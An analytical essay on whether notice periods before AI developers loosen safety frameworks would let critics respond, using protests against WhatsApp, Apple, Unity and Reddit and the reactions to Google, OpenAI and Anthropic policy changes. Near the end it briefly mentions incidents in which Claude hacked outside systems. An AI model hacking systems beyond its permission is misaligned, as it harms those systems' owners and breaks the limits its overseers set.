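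Nearly 590,000 people opposed Facebook's change within 19 days of its announcement, more than all but two of the EPA campaigns drew. But turnout was under 0.1 percent, and the opponents did Facebook very little harm as long as they kept using the site. Because of the turnout requirement, everyone who ignored the vote also made it harder for those who took part to succeed. A notice rule for AI developers could reasonably require a public answer once a fixed number of people had objected, similar to Facebook's 7,000-comment trigger. Critics would never reach a threshold set as a percentage of a chatbot's users.

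### What AI developers have asked the public

On May 8, 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It invited public feedback through an online form for two weeks. No count of the responses is known.

OpenAI later recruited participants instead of waiting for volunteers. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people worldwide to judge how its models should respond to various requests. Their views mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they differed. Recruiting people avoids both empty dockets and fake comments, and it gives a better picture of ordinary opinion than a comment campaign does. However, the company chooses the questions and decides which answers to act on. Participants also have no particular reason to check months later what the company did.

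In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. According to the technology magazine THE Journal, the company had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. This resembles the way an agency proposes a rule before issuing a final one, and it gives outsiders at least three months to object before the code guides development. No count of responses is known for this draft either.

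Both documents mainly concern how models should behave, and any user can have an opinion about that. A safety framework restricts the company, and judging a change to it may require knowing how someone could steal model weights or what a biological weapons test measures. An open invitation to comment on weakening a framework would therefore probably draw fewer responses than one about model behavior, with a larger share from specialists.

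### Finding a flaw and imposing a cost

If notice were meant only to catch mistakes, a dozen comments would be enough. It took only one person, Greenblatt, to point out that outsiders could not tell how many employees Anthropic's footnote excluded. A careful comment like his could lead a developer to fix a problem it had overlooked. If companies respond as the agencies in Shapiro's study did, a thousand more comments making the same point would not persuade the developer any further.

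But a developer usually loosens its policy on purpose. It may understand the objection and want the freedom anyway, in which case a good argument will change its decision only if ignoring it would hurt the company. Critics then need either many people willing to do more than comment or a few with power over the company. Members of Congress seem to have that power in disputes over federal rules. For an AI developer, a major customer, a state attorney general or a group of its own researchers could have it. A formal comment stage is not essential, since companies have sometimes backed down after protests over changes on which they had never invited comments.

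A comment stage could still help a few experts reach the people with power. Suppose that, a week before the policy took effect, a developer had to publish the comments it received and its reasons for rejecting them. An employee or reporter could then find the strongest objection without working it out from the policy's text. The developer's reply would also give reporters something new to write about, weeks after the announcement had stopped being news.

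## What happened to protests when companies announced changes in advance

A company can easily ignore comments, but its users can also leave, its business customers can spend their money elsewhere, and its volunteers can stop working. Several companies have faced that kind of protest after announcing an unpopular change weeks or months ahead. Four of these cases, and one government decision with a gap of nearly six months before it took effect, are the closest available tests of a notice period for AI safety policies. The companies that gave way began to do so within a month. Organized protest lasted longer than public attention usually does, but it seldom resumed on a large scale when the change took effect.

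### WhatsApp, Apple and Unity gave ground

On January 6, 2021, WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging service, began alerting its 2 billion users to new privacy terms. Users had 33 days, until February 8, to accept the terms if they wanted to keep using the app (The Hacker News, 2021). The new terms mainly concerned messages between customers and businesses, but many people feared that Facebook would get access to their private chats.

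VOI's *WhatsApp Delays Privacy Policy Updates Until May* cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that the rival apps Signal and Telegram were downloaded 17.8 million and 15.7 million times between January 5 and 12. Even if every download had come from a different person leaving WhatsApp, the company would have lost less than 2 percent of its users. But people choose a messaging app partly because their friends use it, so departures can spread. *Narratives* (2022), a study of how people discuss privacy and messaging apps, quotes a user who wrote that "many of my friends have made the switch and I followed."

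WhatsApp (2021) dropped the February deadline on January 15, nine days after the first alerts. It said people could review the terms at their own pace before new business features arrived on May 15. Vanian (2021), in *WhatsApp delays privacy policy changes after users defect to rivals*, linked the delay to the departures. WhatsApp blamed misinformation and did not change the substance of the terms. In late May, after the new date had passed, it dropped a plan to limit the app's functions for people who had not accepted.

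On August 5, 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a database of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. It planned to start in the United States later that year. Security researchers and privacy groups warned that governments could make Apple search for other material, and on August 19 more than 90 organizations asked the company to drop the plan. Apple postponed it on September 3, saying it would collect input and make improvements, and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned the plan.

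Unity sells software for building video games. On September 12, 2023, it announced that from January 1 it would charge developers for each installation of a game that had passed certain levels of revenue and installations. The fee would have covered games already on sale. Some studios turned off Unity's advertising service in protest, and others said they would build their next games with a competitor's software.

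Unity apologized five days after announcing the fee. Five days later, it exempted users of its free plan and every game built with an existing version of the software. Its chief executive left in October, and a successor canceled the fee exactly a year after the announcement, before Unity had released the first version the fee would have applied to.

### Reddit waited

Reddit is a website of forums, called subreddits, run by unpaid moderators. On April 18, 2023, it announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, the interface that outside software uses to read and post to the site. The charges began 74 days later, on July 1, but Reddit did not reveal the price until late May.

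The first announcement caused little alarm. Jay Peters's *How Reddit crushed the biggest protest in its history* reports that Christian Selig, who made the popular Reddit app Apollo, was at first optimistic about the change. On May 31 Selig calculated that Apollo would owe about $20 million a year and would have to close, and moderators soon began planning a protest. The people most affected therefore didn't know what they were objecting to until 43 of the 74 days of notice had passed. Reddit's chief executive, Huffman, later told the New York Times that he wished he had been more upfront, according to Slashdot's *Thousands of Subreddits Remain Dark as Reddit Protests Approach Third Week*.

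If an AI developer announced a revision to its safety framework but withheld the text, its critics would have the same problem. A notice period should therefore start only when the developer publishes the exact wording.

The moderators agreed to close their forums for 48 hours from June 12, twelve days after Selig's post. Morris (2023), in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*, put the number closed that morning at nearly 7,200, and Peters gives a peak of more than 8,000. Most of Reddit's more than 100,000 active forums stayed open, but many of the largest closed. Huffman told staff in a memo that "like all blowups on Reddit, this one will pass as well." The memo leaked, and Morris (2023) wrote in a second report that it had strengthened the resolve of protesting moderators, some of whom now promised to keep their forums closed indefinitely.

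The protest still shrank. More than 6,000 forums were closed on June 14, and more than 5,000 were closed a day after the planned 48 hours ended. The next week, Platformer's *What we’re learning from the Reddit blackout* reported that over a third of the forums that had committed to the protest remained private. The number of closed forums fell to 2,503 around June 24 and to about 2,000 as the charges began.

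Between June 12 and the end of the month, the number of closed Reddit forums halved about every nine days, and about a quarter of the peak number were still closed when the changes took effect. On the illustrative curve for Wikipedia page views, little more than 1 percent would have remained after the same 18 days. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a forum stays closed until somebody reopens it, whereas a reader has to come back every day. Reddit also forced the number down by threatening to remove moderators who kept their forums closed. Without those threats, more forums would probably have stayed closed until July.

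Reddit's concessions were small. On June 7, before the blackout, it exempted noncommercial apps designed for people with disabilities and promised to make its own moderation tools more accessible, but it kept the price. Slashdot's *Are the Reddit Protests Over?* relays reports from early August that the last large forums had given up.

Reddit could wait because the people who were angriest brought it little money. Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) point out that the outside apps did not show Reddit's advertisements, so the company would lose no advertising income if their users left and would gain some from each user who switched to the official app. Their paper, *Reddit Rehab*, estimates the gain at $16 million to $18 million a year. Most moderators could also keep working, since, by Reddit's account in Fortune (2023), 93 percent of moderators' actions already took place on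 its website or in its own apps.

### Six months after the net neutrality vote

The Federal Communications Commission voted to repeal the net neutrality rules on December 14, 2017, and the main part of the repeal took effect 179 days later, on June 11, 2018. The largest street protests and most intense campaigning came in the weeks before the vote, when people still hoped to stop the repeal.

Most of the people who kept opposing the repeal afterward were public officials. More than 20 state attorneys general sued in January. Washington State passed its own net neutrality law in March. On May 16 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to restore the federal rules, but the House never took up the measure.

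That Senate vote came five months after the decision, much later than one would expect from decay curves for news events. But the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent regulation, gives senators only a limited time to force a vote, and that deadline kept the issue on the Senate's calendar whether or not the public was still paying attention. No such deadline would apply when an AI developer loosens a voluntary policy, though a lawsuit or a legislative hearing could have the same effect.

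### The five cases compared

In the table, the commission's vote counts as the announcement because it made the decision final. Only Reddit's protest has a running count, so the other peaks are estimates based on when the main events took place.

| Change | Announced | Due to take effect | Took effect | Protest peaked | What remained at the effective date | Did it yield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
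| Net neutrality repeal | December 14, 2017 | No date set at the vote | June 11, 2018 | Weeks before the vote | Lawsuits, state laws, a stalled measure in Congress | No |
| WhatsApp's privacy terms | January 6, 2021 | February 8, 2021 | May 15, 2021 | First ten days | Action by regulators | Delayed after 9 days, with the same terms |
| Apple's photo scanning | August 5, 2021 | Late 2021 | Never | August 2021 | No effective date | Postponed after 29 days, later abandoned |
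| Reddit's data charges | April 18, 2023, with prices in late May | July 1, 2023 | July 1, 2023 | June 12–14 | About 2,000 closed forums, a quarter of the peak | Small exemptions only |
| Unity's installation fee | September 12, 2023 | January 1, 2024 | Never charged | First ten days | No effective date | Cut back after 10 days, later canceled |

### How soon companies gave way

One hypothesis is that a company makes concessions in the first days or not at all. The first half of this hypothesis roughly fits these cases. WhatsApp made concessions after 9 days, Unity after 10 and Apple after 29. Reddit granted an exemption 50 days after its first announcement, but only 7 days after Selig published the price.

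The second half fits less well, because three of the companies later gave up more than they had at first. Apple abandoned its plan after 16 months, Unity canceled its fee after a year, and WhatsApp dropped its remaining penalty after almost five months. Among these five cases, an early concession was a fairly good sign of a later one. All three companies had already made a concession in the first month, while Reddit made only a minor one then and never went further, and the commission made none.

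Mass attention does not explain the later retreats, since few members of the public were probably still following Unity's pricing after a year. Unity was under slower commercial pressure, because studios choose their software again with each new game and a company that has lost developers' trust can keep losing business long after the news coverage stops. An AI developer's business customers can often switch models faster than a studio can switch game software, but most of them have less reason to switch over a weaker safety policy than studios had over Unity's pricing.

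A one-week notice period would have ended before WhatsApp, Apple or Unity changed course, and before Reddit's moderators had organized anything. A thirty-day period would have covered the first concession in every case, counting Reddit's from the day the price became known, though Apple's would have come with only one day to spare. Protesters needed that time to organize. The joint letter to Apple, for example, appeared two weeks after the announcement.

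A quick concession also ends most of the protest, so these cases cannot show how WhatsApp's or Unity's critics would have fared if the company had refused to concede for two months. Reddit did refuse, and its critics had made that easier by announcing in advance that they would stop after 48 hours. One moderator told Peters that the limit was "kind of a silly thing" to plan. Critics of a loosened AI safety policy would do better to tie their protest to the effective date, or to set no end date.

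### Whether the effective date brings a second peak

The other hypothesis is that attention and protest rise again when the change takes effect. Apple's and Unity's changes never took effect, which leaves three cases, and Reddit provides the best evidence of them.

Waltenberger and colleagues identified 9,125 people who had posted in the forums for six third-party apps, and collected the 5.4 million comments they wrote anywhere on Reddit between January and November 2023. The group's comments surged just before the June 12 blackout, dropped sharply during it, and surged again in the week before July 1. On June 30, the last day the apps worked, 331 members of the group posted their final comment of the period, compared with an average of about six a day over the previous six months.

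This is a clear, large second peak, but it happened among people whose apps were about to stop working, and many of them may have left simply because the site had become less convenient. After the shutdown, the number of them active each day was 22 percent lower than before the protests, and 45 percent lower among those who had publicly threatened to quit. The second peak did not spread to people who had lost nothing. In ten of the forums that the group used most, the total number of Reddit users commenting each day hardly changed.

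Google searches for "Mastodon," a social network, and "Fediverse," the larger group of independent sites it belongs to, more than tripled in the week after July 1 and then fell back. Waltenberger and colleagues treat this as a sign that Reddit users were looking for alternatives, but two other events could account for most of the increase. Twitter began limiting how many posts people could read on July 1, and on July 5 Meta launched Threads, a Twitter rival that it promised to connect to the Fediverse. The growth of Lemmy, a Fediverse site much like Reddit, is better evidence. Lemmy went from about 1,400 active users in June to 69,000 in July before falling to around 32,000, compared with Reddit's 73 million daily users.

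WhatsApp's postponed date for its new terms, May 15, 2021, brought a renewed response from a regulator. In April the data protection authority in Hamburg, a permanent body with legal powers, opened an urgent case against Facebook, intending to decide it before that date. On May 11 it banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes for three months. European regulators declined to extend the ban that July. Users are not known to have rushed to rival apps in May as they had in January, and most seem to have accepted the terms or ignored them.

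Research on scheduled events helps explain when a date attracts attention. Lehmann, Ramasco and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamical Classes of Collective Attention in Twitter*, examined about 130 million tweets from late 2008 to May 2009 and found 115 hashtags with an isolated peak in use. For each, they calculated what share of the tweets in a two-week window came before the peak day, on it, and after it. The hashtags fell into four groups:

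- Use built up beforehand and dropped sharply afterward, as with the Masters golf tournament.
- Use began suddenly and then faded, as with a school shooting in the German town of Winnenden.
- Use rose and fell at a similar rate, as with the release of the film *Watchmen*.
- Almost all use came on a single day, as with President Obama's first address to Congress.

A publicly scheduled date does not guarantee that attention will build up before it. Hashtag use built up ahead of the Masters, but hashtags for the British budget and Obama's inauguration, whose dates were also public, followed other patterns. The closest match to a policy change was probably France's adoption of a law on internet piracy, and tweets about it were spread fairly evenly before and after the peak. Attention to a loosened AI safety policy might still build up before its effective date, which would be the best pattern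 for critics because the developer could still withdraw the change.

Lehmann and colleagues did not test for second peaks. They left out peaks less than a week apart and used only the largest peak for each hashtag. They also included only hashtags that at least 500 people had used, so a scheduled date that everyone ignored could not appear in their data.

Rushing, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness*, offer a way to measure whether a subject has come back. They divide time into equal windows and count a return when a subject is active now, was inactive for at least a set number of windows just before, and had been active before that. Their index is the share of all engagement that falls in the windows where a return begins:

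R = Σ r·log(1 + E) / Σ log(1 + E)

E is the engagement in each window, such as likes and comments, and r is 1 if the subject returns in that window and 0 otherwise. The logarithm keeps one window with very high engagement from dominating the result. In one of the paper's invented examples, engagement over six windows is 12, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 14, and R is 0.35. If the windows were weeks, this could describe criticism of a weakened policy announced 35 days in advance. The criticism would last two weeks, stop for three, and return on the day the policy took effect. If it never returned, R would be zero.

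Rushing and colleagues applied the index to YouTube videos on 37 topics. Interest in the Super Bowl halftime show returned eight times in 12 years, and interest in solar eclipses returned seven times in about 16. Interest in all 19 debunked claims they examined, such as the idea that the moon landing was a hoax, returned at least twice. On Wikipedia, where they had daily page views, a burst of reading was 10.7 times as likely to start in a week when interest in a topic returned as in a random week.

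These results show that attention to a topic can return after months of neglect, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. The researchers chose the topics, and all 37 are well known enough to have a Wikipedia article. On YouTube, a topic had to be inactive for about half a year before a return counted, which is longer than most proposed notice periods. Eclipses and halftime shows also give people something new to watch, while the only new fact when a loosened safety policy takes effect may be that a date has passed.

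### Reddit's second attempt

Reddit is now providing something close to a second test case. *Old Reddit could be the next casualty* (Bell, 2026) reported on August 5 that Reddit planned to retire its public API altogether, though the company said then that it would continue to support limited access. On September 30 it published a timetable that ends public access in March 2027. It also said it would shut down its web feeds, which let people follow new posts in other software, on November 13. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) quotes moderators who objected, including one who relied on the feeds to learn of new posts.

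*Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that four days after the timetable appeared, the announcement to moderators had 751 comments and the one to developers had 109. No blackout like the one in 2023 is known to have followed, although the change is more drastic than in 2023 and Reddit has given far more notice.

Some of the difference may come from how Reddit is withdrawing access. It stopped taking new requests on October 31, will start cutting off unregistered apps on January 12, and will end the remaining access in March, so critics have no single day to organize around. App developers helped lead the 2023 protest, and Reddit is now paying $1,000 to each eligible app that moves to Reddit's developer platform. More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered. Many of the moderators and users who cared most may also have left by now.

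An AI developer could also weaken a safety policy in stages, first turning a requirement into a goal, then narrowing the goal, and then dropping it. Each step would have its own notice period and look too small to be worth a protest. To prevent this, a notice rule would have to let critics treat the steps as one change.

Multiple dates also give critics more occasions to return to the subject. When Huffman gave an interview about further changes on October 29, blogger Nick Heer's *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (2026) quoted the September announcements at length alongside the interview. The cutoffs in January and March will better test whether an effective date can revive a protest that started weak.

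### Why these cases may mislead

People remember these five changes because they caused an uproar. Companies announce many others in advance that nobody contests, and a fair sample would include them. WhatsApp's 2016 update is one example. The digital rights group EFF argued that this update made the extreme change to WhatsApp's data sharing, and that the 2021 terms made no extreme change overall. Yet Be Connected's *What does the WhatsApp privacy update mean for you?* (2021), a guide from an Australian government program, reports that the 2016 update went mostly unnoticed. The smaller change drew the larger protest, perhaps because it came with a pop-up and a threat.

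Unlike Reddit, Twitter gave no warning before it cut off outside apps in January 2023. It changed its rules to match about a week later. Waltenberger and colleagues note that the media discussed the cutoff but that it caused no notable disruption on Twitter itself. Notice may have helped Reddit's users organize, since they had a month between learning the price and losing their apps. But Reddit also had moderators who could close large parts of the site, and Twitter had no equivalent. Waltenberger and colleagues conclude that a fairly small group of moderators drove the Reddit protest, and that most ordinary users would not have cared much about the change.

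The people who protested against these companies could usually see what they would lose. Apollo's users were about to lose an app, game developers could estimate their bills, and iPhone owners could imagine a false accusation over a family photo. Most could also leave or withhold something the company needed. But customers lose nothing visible when an AI company loosens its safety framework, and any harm may fall on people who have never used the product, so customers have little personal reason to cancel a subscription.

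Protest against AI developers is therefore likely to be weaker than the table suggests, with fewer people protesting at first and no automatic second peak. A response like the Hamburg authority's seems more likely than one like Reddit's blackout, because it required only one office that knew the date and had the power to act on it. For a wider response, the developer would have to do something visible that the old policy prohibited, such as releasing a model that would have been held back. A notice rule could make this easier to spot by requiring the developer to report any newly permitted actions it was taking, both on the effective date and at the first such release.

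## How long critics and reporters pursued loosened AI safety commitments

Customers lose nothing visible when an AI developer loosens a safety commitment, so the reaction depends on reporters and on people who follow these companies closely. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, most press coverage came within a few days of outsiders noticing the change. Specialists returned to the subject for months, usually because the company had done something else. None of the three companies appears to have restored what it dropped.

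### Four changes and their dates

The peaks in this table are estimates based on when the main articles appeared, since nobody seems to have counted the coverage day by day. The last column gives the latest known criticism, though there may be later examples.

| Change | Published | First outside notice | Peak of coverage | Latest substantial criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge | February 4, 2025 | Same day | February 4–6, 2025 | At least April 2025, from staff |
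| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 15, 2025 | Same day | April 15–16, 2025 | September 2025 |
| Anthropic's version 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | May 23, 2025 | May 23–26, 2025 | December 2025, about its promises in general |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Same day | February 24–25, 2026 | October 2026 |

Google's pledge was part of its 2018 AI Principles, a statement of ethics rather than a safety framework. The principles had listed uses of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025, and the Washington Post reported it that day. Human Rights Watch objected within two days. Google DeepMind also published the second version of its safety framework on February 4, but reporters wrote mostly about the weapons. This change needed no specialist to find it, probably because anyone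 can understand a promise not to build weapons. Google's staff were still citing the deleted pledge after the press had stopped covering it.

OpenAI's revision also drew immediate coverage. TechCrunch reported on April 15 that OpenAI might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a risky system. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, soon pointed out that the company's list of changes didn't mention that it had stopped generally requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). A notice that relied on the developer's summary would have omitted this change.

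The most thorough criticism of that framework took five months to appear. In September 2025, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues published *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, which classified practices by whether the framework required, encouraged or only allowed them. Even a 90-day notice period would have ended before the paper came out. OpenAI does not seem to have changed the framework in response, and August 2026 reports of a rewrite linked it to a security breach.

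Outsiders apparently missed only one of the four changes at first, Anthropic's footnote on insiders. Greenblatt objected to it nine days later, just after the release of Claude Opus 4. That same week the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote about an older edit in *Anthropic Is Quietly Backpedalling on Its Safety Commitments* (2025). Anthropic had promised to define its tests for each new safety level before building models that reached the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, on March 31, almost eight weeks before Lovely's article. Both edits got more scrutiny once there was a model they applied to.

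The fullest explanation of the footnote did not come until February 2026, in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that people had disagreed about what the security standard was for. Some thought it should stop even skilled technical employees with authorized access from stealing the model weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. This explanation would have been useful to Greenblatt in May 2025, when outsiders were guessing at the company's reasons. By the time it appeared, critics were questioning Anthropic's promises more broadly. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post from late 2025, asks Anthropic's employees, among other things, whether the company's leaders would keep a commitment if that meant falling behind in the race.

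Version 3.0 received wider coverage than any of Anthropic's other changes. TIME published an interview about it on the day it took effect, and outlets that seldom cover AI policy soon picked up the story. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while "competitors are blazing ahead."

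But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Anthropic's models in ways the company's usage policy prohibited. A news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026) on February 25 covered the two stories together, noting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met the defense secretary the day before. Three days after the new policy appeared, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The dispute may have brought more reporters to the policy change, but it then became a much bigger story about the same company.

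### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI found that version 3.0 removed this language and the implied promise to pause with it. Anthropic also replaced its commitment to protect its model weights against theft by governments with a recommendation for the whole industry. The company kept its existing safeguards but loosened its commitments about what it would do as its models became more dangerous.

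Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0. He wrote that he had never expected them to produce a voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, to test rules that governments might later adopt, and to help people agree on what the risks were.

Karnofsky says the old policy did the first of these well when its demands were difficult but achievable. Anthropic had promised to make its models hard to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons. Keeping that promise took work from many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes those teams would not have done it without the policy.

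He thought the next set of demands had the opposite effect. They implied that model weights would have to be protected from state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without something like a pause, possibly for years. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far away. The people assessing a model also knew how much it would hurt the company if they found it had crossed a threshold. As GovAI summarizes this argument, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare its models dangerous.

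Karnofsky's other main argument is that a company that paused while the risk was uncertain would seem to be crying wolf. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still lacked convincing evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in this "grey zone."

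Anthropic's official reason was competition. Its policy argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but it applied just as much in 2023. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws.

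Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier statement that developers would delay deployment or development "if needed" to get safeguards in place. The reader thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying." The old policy did contain an exception, but it was in a footnote. According to GovAI, the exception originally applied only in an "extreme emergency," and version 2.0 broadened it to cover a rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a firmer promise.

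Some critics judged the new policy separately from the broken promise. A commenter on Zvi's post about trust called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. A notice period would serve such critics well even if it never changed a policy, because it would embarrass the company.

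A few outsiders got advance notice. TIME reported that Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read an early draft with Anthropic's permission. Painter found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year. Waiting another month would have added little to that time and would have let everyone else read the draft too.

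GovAI's analysis shows how opinion can change with more time. Its researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, say their first reaction was "rather negative," mostly because Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment. They became more positive as they studied the new policy, particularly its requirements for Risk Reports and a public roadmap. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they thought dropping it openly was best. On March 17, three weeks after the policy appeared, they added a passage on Anthropic's commitment to match competitors' better safeguards.

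Williams and Freund still objected that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact, and that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believed that no company could safely act alone.

If other specialists reacted the same way, some of the decline in criticism after a developer loosens a commitment comes from critics changing their minds. Counts of articles or posts can't be used to distinguish this from lost interest. A one-week notice period might capture only the first, angriest reaction, whereas a month would give the developer a chance to persuade careful readers.

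### Criticism eight months later

The best evidence that scrutiny can last comes from October 2026, when someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticized both the bill and the company's defense of it. On October 19, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was still not addressing the central issue.

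Calvin's post came 237 days after version 3.0 and listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. Mowshowitz sets them out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The fifth was that version 3.0 had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The sixth was that the company had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses its models internally. Most of the others concerned its spending on computing power, its use of AI to speed up research, and its recent statements to Congress and the public.

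Amodei answered two days later. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the reply had more than 800,000 views within hours. Amodei listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money but improved safety. One was withholding its Mythos models from general release between February and June while it strengthened their protections against hacking. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled three of Calvin's points better, including the draft bill and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside systems. Amodei conceded nothing on version 3.0 or the compliance framework and defended both as necessary for flexibility.

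So a critic could still get a detailed public answer from a chief executive eight months after a company loosened its commitments. But Calvin wrote because of the leaked bill and used version 3.0 as supporting evidence. An old loosening seems to stay useful to critics as an example long after it has stopped being their main subject. Such criticism could damage a company's reputation over years, but it is unlikely to resume just because a change takes effect.

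It is harder to judge whether the late criticism changed anything. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That was nine months after it had dropped the promise to pause. The old promise covered training as well as release, though, and Anthropic can end the current pause at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," while proposing legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

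Calvin probably deserves little credit for the pause. Coxon had resigned in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its assessments of AI-driven research had become more worrying. The company had also begun work on a new promise before Calvin's post could have had any effect. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a roadmap, dated the same day as the post, in which Anthropic said it would produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

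The criticism that demonstrably changed the text of Anthropic's policy came early and called for only small changes. It led to the corrections in version 3.1, one of which stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it to, though the company did not promise that it would.

### Inspections and alarms

Political scientists have long studied how a busy public body can supervise an organization that knows more than it does. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to oversee federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress checks a sample of an agency's activities for violations on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Congress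 then steps in when someone complains.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms to patrols for good reason. Patrols waste time on activities that harm nobody and can miss violations outside the sample. Alarms direct attention to problems that voters care about, and the people who complain do much of the work of finding them. Congress could therefore be supervising agencies efficiently even when it seemed to neglect them.

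People who are harmed can prompt action only if they know about the harm, have a way to complain and can reach an official with the power to act. Unity's customers met most of these conditions, but the people whom a loosened safety framework might harm do not know they are at risk. If Anthropic's footnote made a theft more likely, the eventual victims would not have known in May 2025 that it affected them. Also, no authority has to respond to complaints about a voluntary policy.

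AI safety therefore needs more routine inspection than McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress needed. A notice rule would make inspection easier, because people would know which document had changed and how long they had to object, but it would not require anyone to consider their objections.

Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds and redaction rules, so reporters had a list of revisions to work from. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) led instead with the more alarming news that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A regular report can bring scrutiny back months after a policy changes, but reporters will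 cover the most dramatic thing in it.

Anthropic also relies on its employees to raise concerns about redactions. Under version 3.4, an outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Company officials or its trustees decide whether the omissions are that serious. According to the policy, many employees will see the unredacted text and can raise concerns if that decision is wrong. But version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted text, so fewer could raise concerns.

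### What standing watchers can see, publish and force

Automated trackers and raters both follow AI developers continuously. Trackers such as ConductAtlas only find edits, while raters also judge them. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades safety frameworks, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after version 2.0 of the company's framework replaced specific requirements with more general ones in October 2024, but Anthropic kept the general requirements.

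Specialist newsletters compare documents that few other people read together. In November, Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noticed an apparent contradiction between two documents. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, but a technical document dated the day before said that the company did not think its newest model met it. Zinner concluded that these statements could both be true because the filing was based on what Anthropic expected from future models. A general reporter might have written that the company had contradicted itself or missed the second document.

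Some of this writing is now partly automated. Zinner shares the byline with a bot, and Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish brief on the same announcement, was written by AI and reviewed by a person. Automation makes it easier to keep covering a policy after public interest fades. However, the brief is a one-minute read that relies on the Financial Times and a statement by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, so it mostly spreads existing scrutiny.

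Since the autumn of 2026, some outsiders have also worked inside the companies. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's plan on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

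| Watcher | Can see | Can publish | Can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trackers | Public pages and earlier versions of them | Every edit, at once | Nothing |
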